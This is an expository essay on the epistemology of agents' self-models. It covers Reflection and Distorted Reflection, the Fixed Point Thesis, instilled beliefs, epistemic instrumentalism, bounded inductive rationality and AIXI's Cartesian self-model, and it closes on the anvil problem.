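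A robot without a status table satisfies the ban on higher-order errors because it has no beliefs about its own reliability. Christensen argues that lacking such beliefs doesn't excuse an agent from allowing for its own mistakes. For example, if someone is certain that it's four o'clock because their watch shows that time, and has never considered that the watch might be wrong, their certainty is irrational.

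### Trusting one's future beliefs

Sometimes an agent can foresee that it will reason badly. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells agents to treat their future selves as experts. If Cr₀ is an agent's present credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, and Cr₁ is its credence at some later time, the principle is

$$\mathrm{Cr}_0\big(A\mid \mathrm{Cr}_1(A)=r\big)=r$$

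Supposing it will later believe *A* to degree *r*, the agent should believe *A* to degree *r* now. A robot that is certain it will later be 80% confident of rain should be 80% confident now. Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that if the robot doesn't know what it will think, its present credence should be the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it is to have each.

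Christensen's counterexample, which Briggs retells, is an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take LSQ, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. That is plainly wrong, because taking the drug is no evidence that you can fly. In a more ordinary example from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), someone foresees that after ten drinks they will be sure they can drive safely. In both cases the agent foresees having a false belief about its own abilities and knows that the belief will have a bad cause.

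Forgetting creates exceptions too. In another of the examples Briggs collects, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, but you expect to forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of nights. You shouldn't lower your confidence that you are eating spaghetti to 10% while the plate is in front of you. For the same reason, a robot that knows its slip log will be erased tonight should keep using the log today.

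Van Fraassen originally argued for Reflection on the grounds that anyone who breaks it will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you will take LSQ, and only a 1% chance that you can fly if you do. You would then think it fair to sell a ticket for 1 cent that pays $1 if you can fly, with the sale cancelled if you don't take the drug. You would also bet 49 cents at even odds that you will take it. If you take the drug, you win the 49 cents but willingly buy the ticket back for 99 cents, so you lose 49 cents overall. If you don't take it, you lose the 49-cent bet.

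Briggs replies that such a loss can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. An incoherent agent has beliefs that can't all be true together, while a self-doubting agent only suspects itself of incoherence, and may have good evidence for the suspicion. The LSQ bets reveal self-doubt, which Briggs regards as a less serious failing. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, holds that many of the counterexamples need adjusting but agrees that an agent can break Reflection without being incoherent.

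According to Briggs, an agent should obey Reflection if it is certain of two things: that it will learn only truths, and that it will respond to them as it now thinks it should. Few agents can be certain of either, so Briggs also gives a version for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

$$\mathrm{Cr}_0\big(A\mid \mathrm{Cr}_1(A)=r\big)=r-D_r$$

Here *D* is how far the agent expects its future credence *r* to exceed what its evidence will then support, by its present standards. In the simplest LSQ case, *D* is the whole difference between 99% and your present confidence that you can fly, so the formula leaves that confidence unchanged.

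Partial trust gives a result in between. Suppose a robot expects to be 99% confident tonight that it can cross the cliff safely. It thinks there is an even chance that its planner will be working properly and the evidence will justify this confidence. Otherwise, a low battery will have impaired the planner, and the evidence will justify only 78% confidence. Then *D* is half of 21 points, or 10.5, so the robot should now be 88.5% confident that it can cross safely, on the supposition that it will be 99% confident tonight.

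The correction is also zero if an agent expects its overconfidence and underconfidence to balance out. The agent then satisfies Reflection without trusting its future judgement, which Briggs calls a kind of lucky coincidence.

### Mistakes about rationality itself

Evidentialism seems to allow rational false beliefs about any subject. Titelbaum argues for an exception, which he calls the Fixed Point Thesis. On his view, mistaken beliefs about what rationality requires are irrational, even when they come from the most authoritative teacher.

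Titelbaum's argument starts from the claim that it is always irrational to hold a belief while also believing that it is irrational to hold it, a combination called epistemic akrasia. Suppose that a robot's evidence requires it to believe that it slips, but also permits it to believe that this belief would be irrational. Suppose the robot forms the second belief. If it then drops the belief that it slips, it fails to believe what its evidence requires. If it keeps that belief, it is akratic. Either way it is irrational, so the evidence can't have permitted the second belief. Titelbaum then extends the conclusion to other mistakes about rationality, including mistakes about what it requires in situations the agent isn't in.

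The thesis covers only a small part of a self-model, the agent's view of how it ought to reason. Titelbaum limits it to truths that one can know without observation, which excludes the agent's body, abilities and future actions. He says that an agent can be wrong about its situation, or even about which beliefs it holds, without making a rational mistake. Suppose that the robot with 25 recorded slips judges its planner's figure of zero to be rational. Under the thesis, this counts as a rational mistake if the robot has read the log correctly but thinks that recorded slips are no evidence of a risk of slipping, but not if it has misread the log as empty.

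Titelbaum's thesis concerns beliefs about what one should believe, whereas the requirement that Smithies defends concerns beliefs about what one does believe.

Christensen rejects Titelbaum's starting point. He imagines Dara, a student whose professors all teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They admit that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but deny that they are rational. Dara has good reason to trust these experts. He also has good reason to believe his sandwich won't poison him, since no sandwich has before. Christensen thinks Dara should believe the experts and also believe the sandwich is safe, even though he will then regard that second belief as irrational.

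Akrasia usually looks absurd because an irrational belief is likely to be false. If a detective learns that he misreads evidence when he is tired, he should stop trusting the conclusion he reached late last night. According to Dara's theory, however, his own belief is irrational but probably true, so Dara has no such reason to give it up.

Titelbaum could answer that Dara can discover by reflection alone that the professors are wrong, and that no testimony outweighs what reflection can show. Christensen replies that evidence of hypoxia can undermine Amelia's confidence in a valid deduction, so expert testimony can likewise undermine Dara's confidence in a correct theory of rationality. Anyone who thinks Amelia should stay confident in her deduction will find this unconvincing.

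### Beliefs that designers chose

A built agent starts with some beliefs that it didn't get from its own observations. Even the Bayesian estimate from the slip log began with the assumption that every slip chance was equally likely, which an engineer would have had to choose. Whether such beliefs can be rational depends partly on what counts as the agent's evidence.

In the easiest case, the designers give the agent evidence they have gathered. Suppose a factory tests robots of the same make, finds one slip in 10,000 steps, and records the result on a data sheet that each new robot can read. A robot with a defective foot then has a false belief about its grip, but the belief is rational because it rests on good testimony. A language model whose developers tell it something false about its situation may also have a false but rational belief, provided it has no reason to distrust them.

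Suppose instead that the designers chose the same figure because they wanted a bold robot, and the robot doesn't know where the figure came from. A strict evidentialist would call it irrational for the robot to believe the figure without evidence. But at first the robot has no evidence for any other figure either, and its planner needs one. More leniently, Christensen suggests that someone who has never seen a mirage may be entitled to trust their eyes by default, though not to be certain of what they see. If the same holds for instilled beliefs, the robot may rationally start with the false figure and keep it until it finds evidence against it or its source. Some epistemologists go further and let an agent's past beliefs affect what it may believe now, but Titelbaum points out that this means giving up evidentialism.

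The robot's choice depends on how firmly the designers instil a belief as well as on what the belief is. Suppose they give the starting figure as much weight as 10,000 practice steps with one slip. After the robot records 25 slips in 1,000 steps of its own, its estimate is 26/11,000, or about 0.24%. That is still below the 0.43% at which the detour becomes the better route, so the robot takes the edge.

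The robot's 25 slips in 1,000 steps are strong evidence that it differs from the robots the factory tested, because the factory's figure implies an average of only 0.1 slips per 1,000 steps. This counts against combining the factory's data with the robot's log, even if the factory really carried out the 10,000 steps. If nobody took those steps, the robot is giving invented data ten times the weight of its own experience. An evidentialist can call the result irrational even though the robot applied the formula correctly.

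Designers could also make the robot certain that it never slips. It would then attribute every recorded slip to a sensor error, so no log could change this belief. This is an extreme case of learning from a misspecified model.

A robot that isn't certain can also learn where its belief came from. If it reads in a design document that engineers chose the figure to make the robot bold, it has the same kind of evidence as someone who learns that their coffee was drugged. By Independence, it shouldn't defend the figure with calculations that already assume the figure is right. Once it sets the invented steps aside and returns to equal starting chances, it calculates 2.6% from its own log and takes the detour.

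Training can also change how an agent weighs evidence, which makes the new beliefs harder to assess. Briggs describes an agnostic considering studying at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. They should become more confident now if they expect the course to make them better at gathering evidence, but the prediction gives them no reason to change their mind if they expect the course to spoil their judgement. An agent that expects its developers to retrain it must likewise use its current standards to assess the beliefs it will acquire.

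Those standards may come from earlier training. Titelbaum discusses Jane, who learned a false rule of logical consistency from a persuasive teacher. On his view, no amount of teaching can make it rational for her to believe the rule. On Christensen's view, it can be rational if she has good enough reason to trust her teacher. It would then also be rational for an agent to believe a false standard that all its trainers endorsed, if it had good enough reason to trust them.

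## The view that usefulness decides

For an evidentialist, the overcautious robot is irrational to believe it has a 20% chance of slipping if its log supports a lower number, even at a cliff where the belief doesn't reduce its reward. Epistemic instrumentalists think a belief, or a way of forming beliefs, is rational because it serves the believer's goals, so they might count a harmless mistake about oneself as rational. Their verdict depends on which goals count and on whether they judge the belief itself or the rule that produced it.

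### Truth, reward and total accuracy

The most cautious instrumentalists recognise only one goal, to have true beliefs and avoid false ones. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, opposes instrumentalism but explains that this goal would give people a reason to follow their evidence, because they have no more effective way of reaching the truth. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, quotes the philosopher Richard Foley, who describes the goal as believing now what is true and not believing now what is false. Because the goal concerns present beliefs, a false belief can't serve it by leading to true ones later. On this view, a robot that has logged 25 slips in 1,000 steps and still believes in a 20% slip chance is irrational, as an evidentialist would also say.

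Pragmatists hold that any goal can bear on whether a belief is rational. Worsnip lists Stephen Stich (1990) and Susanna Rinard (2017) among the philosophers who hold that there are no distinctively epistemic reasons for belief. If they are right, reward can count in favour of a belief as it counts in favour of an action. The 20% belief is then rational at a cliff where it loses no points, but the belief that one never slips is not rational, because it loses 17 points a run. This assumes that "useful" means useful in fact. A pragmatist who instead goes by what the robot could expect from its evidence would excuse it for believing that it never slips if its faulty sensor had never recorded a slip.

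Epistemic consequentialists value only truth, but they add it up over everything the agent believes, now and later. This requires a measure of accuracy, and a common one squares the gap between a belief and the truth. The belief that the robot never slips is off by 2.5 percentage points and the belief that it slips 20% of the time is off by 17.5, so this measure rates the 20% belief 49 times worse, even though it is the one that loses no reward. A logarithmic measure reverses the ranking because it gives an infinite penalty when the robot slips after believing that it never would.

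Consequentialists also have to count what a belief leads to. A mapping robot, for example, might always head home with plenty of charge in reserve. If it believes its battery is slightly larger than it is, it stays out longer, still gets home, and correctly maps 40 more rooms. This false belief about itself has led to many true beliefs about the building, so the false belief may be rational on this view. Someone who holds Foley's goal would disagree, and a pragmatist would want to know how valuable it was to map those rooms.

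Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, separates two questions that these views tend to mix up, namely what the rules of rational belief require and why anyone should follow them. Someone could agree with evidentialists that rational belief follows the evidence, but hold that an agent has a reason to be rational only when this serves its goals. The 20% belief would then be irrational, but the robot would have no reason to correct it at the single cliff.

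### Judging a belief or a rule

An instrumentalist can judge each belief by its own effects, or judge the rule that produced it by how well that rule works in general. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* uses "teleology" for theories of this kind and lists beliefs, methods of inquiry, belief-forming processes and habits of mind among the things they assess.

The choice matters for the overcautious robot. Its 20% belief is harmless at one cliff, but a rule of always assuming 20% loses reward wherever the detour is 40 steps long. If a robot with 25 slips in 1,000 steps followed the rule of estimating its slip chance from its log, it would take the best route at both kinds of cliff. Rule instrumentalists can therefore agree with evidentialists about most beliefs without valuing evidence for its own sake.

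Worsnip objects that this agreement is unstable. If only goals matter, it is hard to see why an agent should follow a generally useful rule when doing so clearly does nothing for its goals. Moral philosophers who judge actions by rules can at least argue that one shouldn't act in ways that would be terrible if everyone did, but Worsnip finds no comparable argument for rules of belief.

One answer is that exceptions are usually not worth looking for, because agents can rarely tell in advance which mistakes will be harmless. A robot that keeps a false slip chance because the next cliff has a short detour must know about that cliff, remember that the figure is wrong, and correct it in time for the cliff after that. Following the log everywhere may be simpler. This argument doesn't apply when an agent already knows that an exception is safe and takes no extra effort. A rule instrumentalist who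 still requires the agent to follow the log in that case must value something besides the agent's goals.

### An agent that wants only reward

Instrumentalists who write about people can hope that everyone cares about truth to some degree. By definition, an agent that only maximises reward does not care about truth for its own sake. If it follows its evidence, it does so only because true beliefs earn reward, so it has no interest in true beliefs that earn none. On Foley's version of instrumentalism, such an agent has no reason to believe anything unless the goal of truth can be a means to reward.

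Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, argues that accurate belief can be one of a person's goals even if they never adopted it as one. He compares it to health, which helps people get whatever else they want, whether a career, a marriage or a better golf swing. He calls this an embedded goal, meaning one that promotes many of a person's other goals. People can have embedded goals without knowing it. A child playing a first game of chess wants to win, and so has the embedded goal of castling early, even if nobody has taught the child about castling. In the same way, a reward-maximiser would have the embedded goal of an accurate self-model, even if its program contained no reference to truth, provided that accuracy helps it earn reward in a wide enough range of situations.

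A machine may differ from a person in the range of its goals. Willoughby argues that many unstable goals together give stable reasons for accuracy, because when one goal lapses, hundreds of others still give a reason to be accurate. He also counts social reasons, such as wanting others to trust one's judgement, and the risk that a person who gets used to ignoring evidence won't be able to follow it when the stakes are high. A household robot with hundreds of tasks is in roughly the position he describes. For a robot that only ever crosses one cliff, accuracy about its footing stops mattering above 0.43%, and accuracy about most of its other features may never matter.

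### Evidence and the indifferent

In 2003, Thomas Kelly based the best-known objection to instrumentalism on this sort of indifference. He said he had no interest in whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and no goal that a true belief about it would serve. Yet if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it. Someone who had been trying to find out would have the same reason, so the reason can't come from Kelly's goals.

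A robot might likewise see its own serial number in a mirror. Even if nothing it will ever do for reward depends on the number, it has a reason to believe what it has seen, according to Kelly's argument.

Sharadin, who is an instrumentalist, sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- the reason to follow one's evidence applies to every agent;
- that reason depends on the agent's goals;
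- reasons that depend on goals never apply to every agent.

Instrumentalists have usually rejected the last claim. Some say that all believers share an interest in truth as such. Sharadin replies that Kelly seems to lack this interest, and that it would be circular to insist he must have it because the reason applies to everyone. Others say that true beliefs help with any goal. Hilary Kornblith points out that even choosing between two toasters requires true beliefs about what each would do and what one values. Mark Schroeder adds that beliefs are connected, so a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead to other mistakes that cause trouble when buying shoes.

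These arguments show that truth is nearly always useful, but they are meant to defend the claim that it is always useful. Sharadin imagines someone who would only be devastated by the truth about a fatal illness, and who has no goal that knowing it would serve. He therefore rejects the first claim instead. The reason to follow one's evidence does not apply to every agent on every subject, but it can seem to, because people often care about the truth and true beliefs serve many of their purposes.

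This answer is easier for Sharadin to defend for a reward-maximiser than for a person, because few people have a firm intuition that a robot reasons badly when it discards its serial number. A robot that saw the number clearly and then believed a different one would be odder, and the instrumentalist can say only that the false belief does no harm.

Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, asked members of the public about such cases. In one story, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the state beverage of Delaware is milk, a subject she has no interest in. Of 189 Americans in the first survey, 109 rejected at least one of the conditions Kelly builds into his cases, and 69 thought the character would prefer a true belief to a false one. In a second survey of 301 people, 174 rejected a condition. Those who took the cases largely as Kelly meant them agreed with him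 that the character ought to believe what the evidence supports, with average ratings of about 5.5 and 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

Müller and Díaz then tested the explanations of the verdict together. Only one predicted whether people thought that Nancy ought to believe her friend, namely that she *should* prefer to believe in line with the available information, whether or not she does. Some instrumentalists say this too, since they base reasons for belief on the goals an agent ought to have. The result helps them only somewhat, because "she should prefer to believe in line with the information" is close in meaning to "she ought to believe it", so people who accept the one could be expected to accept the other. It is also unclear what goals a reward-maximiser ought to have besides reward. Its designers or users may think that it should care about truth, but that is their goal for it.

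Steglich-Petersen and Skipper develop a version of this idea in *Instrumental reasons for belief*. They think that evidence for a claim, by itself, only permits a person to believe it. A person's evidence supports endless trivial claims, such as that either the earth isn't flat or Shanghai has an odd number of tables, and nobody has to believe them all. A person has a positive reason to believe a claim when they also have a reason to want the truth on the question. The strength of that positive reason depends on how strong their reason for wanting the truth is and how likely the belief is to be true. A robot at a cliff has a strong reason to want the truth about its footing, so 25 logged slips give it a strong reason to believe that it slips. Evidence about its serial number only permits it to form a belief, because it has no such reason to want the truth about that.

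Worsnip accepts that nobody has to believe claims they have never considered, but he argues that someone who is considering a question must believe the answer that decisive evidence supports. In his example, someone wondering how many unicycles there are in Mexico City gets decisive evidence that there are 5,327. The only acceptable response is to believe it, however little they care about the answer. Both sides can agree that a false belief held against the evidence is never fully acceptable. They disagree about whether an agent may leave a question unanswered once it has raised it. A gap in a self-model can be harmful, as in the earlier example of the robot whose self-model had no entry for slipping.

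### One false belief for many true ones

A different objection applies to consequentialists about belief, who do care about truth. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, observes that most epistemologists explain what people ought to believe by the value of true beliefs, or something similar, and argues that they shouldn't. In ethics, theories that explain right action by good results can approve of cutting up one person for organs that will save five. Critics say such theories ignore the separateness of persons, because a gain for the five does not compensate the one. Berker thinks consequentialists about belief ignore the separateness of propositions in the same way. The mapping robot's 40 correctly mapped rooms have no bearing on the size of its battery, so they can't make it rational for the robot to be wrong about the battery.

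Piller questions the comparison between persons and propositions, since each person deserves respect and could complain of being sacrificed, whereas a proposition can't complain of being disbelieved. He offers this as a warning about borrowing from ethics, not as a refutation of Berker. Sharadin goes further in *Epistemic Consequentialism*. He argues that if "separateness" means the same for propositions as for persons, it doesn't support a ban on trading one belief for others, and that if it means something else, nobody has explained what.

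These replies weaken the metaphor, but many people will still think the robot is wrong to believe in the larger battery. *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, by Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, defends the view using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. One natural way to measure a process is by the beliefs it directly produces. On that measure, the process that overstates the battery gets no credit for the beliefs about the rooms, because the cameras and the mapping program produced them.

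A reliable rule can still accept false beliefs on some steps in exchange for true beliefs on most. Suppose a robot follows the rule "believe that the next step along the edge is safe", whatever its sensors detect. If the chance of slipping is 2.5%, the belief is true 97.5% of the time. But when the robot's foot is already sliding, the rule gives it a false belief that its own sensors contradict, and the rule's success on other steps does not justify that belief. A reliabilist can demand a finer description of the process that includes the sensor readings, but an evidentialist will suspect that the reliabilist is refining the description until it matches the evidence.

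### Emily and the imps

Hilary Greaves devised a case in 2013 in which the trade happens all at once and the numbers are exact. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) retells it. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *x*/2. Each therefore has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

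Emily has to form a belief about each of the ten as well. Let the squared gap between a belief and the truth measure its error. The best she can do for a child who will come out with probability *p* is to believe it to degree *p*, which gives an average error of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding her error about the child in front of her, her expected total is

$$(1-x)^2+10\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)\frac{x}{2}=1+3x-1.5x^2$$

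If she believes her eyes, *x* is 1 and her total error is 2.5. If she denies that the child is there, *x* is 0 and her total error is 1, all of it from the denial. No value in between gives a lower total, so to be as accurate as possible she should disbelieve her eyes. With *n* children in the summerhouse, believing her eyes gives an error of *n*/4 and the denial still gives 1, so the denial is more accurate when there are more than four children. The result also depends on how one measures error, as Konek and Levinstein note, but for any measure one can construct a case with the same result.

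Greaves concluded that a view which ranks beliefs by the accuracy they lead to can't capture what we mean by rational belief. Konek and Levinstein reply that the view needs a distinction between adopting a belief and being in the state of believing it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the mistake is in the record. Acts are good when they make the world fit one's desires, while beliefs are good when they fit the world.

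By this standard, Emily's denial is a bad record. Once she has adopted it and the ten children are on their way, she can tell that believing all eleven children are or will be outside would fit the world better. Those beliefs would have an error of 0, while hers have an error of 1. If she actually switched to them, about five of the children would stay indoors and her error would average 5, but this standard does not count the effects of switching. Konek and Levinstein conclude that adopting the denial is the best thing Emily can do if she wants only accuracy, but that she is irrational to be in the resulting state.

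Konek and Levinstein's reply saves consequentialism from the imp case, but it gives up the view's distinctive verdict on useful false self-models. That verdict depended on counting a belief's effects, which they no longer do when judging whether the belief is rational, so their reply removes the defence of the mapping robot. Cases like Emily's are also easier to find among beliefs about oneself than among beliefs about one's surroundings, since what an agent believes about its abilities affects what it attempts, and so whether its other predictions come true.

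### A prize for believing

The same distinction is a problem for pragmatists. Barnett used it when he said that a cash prize makes it rational to press a button that produces a belief, but not to hold the belief. Suppose an operator gives the slipping robot 20 extra points for every run in which its planner uses a slip chance of zero. Using zero loses the robot about 17 points on the edge, so it comes out nearly 3 points ahead. On Barnett's view, the extra points give the robot a reason to change its planner, but not a reason to think that it never slips.

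Worsnip supports this with an ordinary conversation in which someone tells you, in July 2022, that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer, and you ask what reason there is to believe it. If they answer that the thought is comforting, they haven't understood the question. He also describes a person with an anxiety disorder who has good evidence that they may lose their job, but whose disorder would get worse if they believed it. A pragmatist can weigh the usefulness of knowing against the harm of worrying, but both are practical considerations, and neither has a special role in determining what the evidence supports.

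Pragmatists can answer that they never claimed to offer a separate verdict on the evidence. Being well rested is good for a person whether or not anyone chose it, and believing something might be good in the same way. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper take a middle position, on which practical reasons for belief can outweigh epistemic ones. A belief that the evidence doesn't support may then be permissible overall, though still defective in some way.

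An agent that tries to choose its own beliefs by their usefulness still faces a practical difficulty. The robot has to use the true slip chance, and so believe it, to work out that setting the figure to zero would lose 17 points and that the prize is worth more. It can then overwrite the figure, but afterwards it can no longer see why it did, or tell when a smaller prize or a more dangerous cliff has made the change a net loss. A designer who keeps the true figure on a separate machine doesn't have this problem. Usefulness is therefore easier to apply as a standard for those who build or train an agent than as a rule for the agent's own thinking.

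### Agents that test promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a mathematical account of rationality close in spirit to instrumentalism. Its agent has limited computing power, so it can't be expected to work out everything that follows from what it knows. The agent judges hypotheses by whether acting on them earns the reward they predict.

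The agent faces an endless series of choices. In round *t* it picks an option, makes an estimate *e* of the reward it will get, and receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. A hypothesis works like a rival adviser: in each round it recommends an option and promises a reward *h*. To be rational, the agent must meet two conditions. It must not go on overestimating its reward, which means that in the long run the average of

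$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

must not stay above zero. It must also take its rivals seriously. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to follow its recommendation in some rounds as a test. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record on those tests, the sum of *r* − *h*, falls without limit.

The slipping robot shows how the conditions work together. If each run counts as one choice, and the totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 110 and dividing by 100, a run along the edge without a fall scores 1.00, the 14-step detour scores 0.96, and the edge averages about 0.79. A robot that always takes the edge because it believes that it never slips will always estimate 1.00 and overestimate by 0.21 on average, so it is irrational. Lowering its estimate to 0.79 and staying on the edge would not satisfy the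 theory, because the hypothesis "take the detour and get 0.96" would then promise more than the robot's estimate in every run, and the robot would get 0.96 whenever it tested the hypothesis. The robot has to raise its estimate to at least 0.96, and it can only average that much by taking the detour almost every time.

The robot must still walk the edge occasionally to test the hypothesis "take the edge and get 1.00", because the promised 1.00 is more than 0.96. These tests can become rarer and rarer. The hypothesis loses about 0.21 per test, or about 21 points over 100 tests.

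Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can run such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can build up enough wealth to bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually loses almost no reward by giving these second chances.

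Such an agent needs very little self-knowledge. Its estimates of its own reward must not be too high on average, though they may be too low. It need not represent its body, its skills or its beliefs. At the cliff with the short detour, for example, the overcautious robot estimates 0.96 and gets 0.96, so it may believe in a 20% slip chance forever as long as it sometimes tests the predicted reward of 1.00. A hypothesis with the correct slip chance would predict only 0.79 for the edge, which gives the robot no reason to test it. At a cliff with a 40-step detour, which scores 0.70, the same hypothesis predicts more than the robot's estimate and is right, so the robot has to start taking the edge there. The theory therefore requires the robot to correct its behaviour where the false belief loses reward, but the robot need not store the true slip chance.

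The theory is stricter than pragmatism on one subject, the agent's estimates of its reward. A pragmatist could approve of an agent that earned more reward by permanently overestimating it, but that agent would fail the theory's first condition however much it earned.

The agent also does not need to know what it is about to do. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option, which always gives a reward of ½, and a risky one, which gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. Their agent avoids this by learning from the rewards it gets. The risky option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, while the hypothesis "take the safe option and get ½" always predicts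 the reward correctly, so the agent learns to take the safe option almost every time.

If the agent tests every hypothesis that fits within some limit, it also needs more computing power than any of those hypotheses, except in trivial cases. It can therefore compare itself with every simpler rival, but the hypotheses it tests never include its own complete procedure.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. A robot could spend its first million runs believing that it never slips, fall in about 224,000 of them, and still count as rational if it learned afterwards. The theory also covers only the reward of the current round. If each walk along the edge wore down the robot's foot and made later falls more likely, the robot could stay wrong about the wear indefinitely and still count as rational, provided that it kept choosing well for the current run.

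## The view that predicting one's rewards is enough

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that chooses well while knowing almost nothing about itself, as long as it doesn't keep overestimating its reward. A stronger view is that an agent needs only to predict what it will observe, and how much reward it will get, after each available action, and that a fact about the agent itself matters only if it changes those predictions. On this view, the slipping robot went wrong because it expected more reward on the cliff path than it got, regardless of whether its feet or the rock caused the slip.

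AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the clearest model of such an agent. It has unlimited computing power and considers every world that a computer program could describe. But it plans as if nothing in those worlds could alter its reasoning, so it is a powerful reward-maximiser with a false model of itself.

### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step *t*, AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. In the simplest version, where *m* is the last step, it chooses as follows:

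$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(r_t+\cdots+r_m\right)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The second line gives AIXI's beliefs. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and each program *p* is a possible world that reads AIXI's actions and prints percepts in response. The sum covers every program that would print exactly the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₘ in response to the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. Since the past percepts are already fixed, this excludes any program that doesn't reproduce them. A program of length ℓ bits has weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

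The first line gives AIXI's plan and is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI adds up the reward from now until the last step and multiplies the total by the weight of the percepts that would bring it. Each Σ sums over all the percepts that might come next, each "max" picks the best action at a later step, and "arg max" returns the current action with the highest weighted total.

This scheme needs no separate model for most facts about an agent's body, because the programs describe its feet, arms and battery as part of the world. If AIXI controlled the slipping robot on the practice floor, programs without slips would soon fail to match its observations, and its predicted chance of a slip would settle near the true 2.5%.

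### The player outside the game

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, one that models itself as standing outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain.

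AIXI's formula contains the same assumption. It sums (Σ) over each future percept because AIXI doesn't know what it will see, but takes the maximum (max) over each future action on the assumption that AIXI will choose the best one when the time comes. It doesn't sum over the ways those actions might turn out differently, for instance because someone has damaged AIXI's chip or replaced its program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as believing that its policy is fixed and that no event in the world can overwrite it.

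AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses. They are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI exactly, so if AIXI somehow ran inside a world, its model would be misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses would describe that world correctly. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs that have a length of at most *l* and take at most time *t* per step. But AIXI*tl* takes roughly *t* × 2ˡ per step. If it considers programs of up to 1,000 bits, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ times as long as any of them, so it isn't among its own hypotheses either.

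None of this violates the rule against false beliefs about one's own beliefs, because AIXI has no beliefs about its beliefs. The error is in how it plans, and it has no stored entry to look up and correct.

### Death as one more observation

Rob Bensinger, a critic of AIXI, thinks an AIXI running on a computer inside a robot might drop an anvil on that computer to see what would happen. Critics call this the anvil problem. AIXI can learn that the anvil will smash the computer, but it will still plan what to do afterwards.

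An anonymous AIXI specialist replied to Bensinger that prediction can handle such cases. For a reward-maximiser, the specialist argued, dying is no different from observing "black" or "nothing" forever with a fixed reward, which might be the worst possible or neutral. A program can describe that sequence, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI may not predict that anvils are dangerous before it has any relevant experience, but neither does any other learner, including a child.

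The specialist treats tampering in the same way. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, someone alters the chip so that the command for the left arm moves the right arm. AIXI will think that it chose the left arm and will see the right one move. A world with swapped commands is still computable, so AIXI can learn to act in it. If the alteration followed no computable rule, AIXI couldn't learn it, but no computable agent could either. AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, and the specialist suspects that no agent can, but offers no proof.

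Hutter also expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, according to a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him. Just as a person writing on paper sees their own hand, AIXI could watch itself through its camera and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces its actions.

### Why AIXI may not expect to die

Bensinger's main reply is about simplicity. AIXI acts on the hypotheses with the most weight, so it isn't enough for the right hypothesis to be among those it considers. A program that matches everything AIXI has seen so far and then prints blanks forever needs an extra rule for when the blanks begin. Some program without that rule will match the past just as well and be shorter.

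If the rule takes 20 extra bits, for example, AIXI considers permanent blankness about a million times less likely than life going on. If it stood to lose 10,000 points of future reward, it would count the risk as a loss of about a hundredth of a point, so it would drop the anvil if it expected to gain a fiftieth of a point from the experiment.

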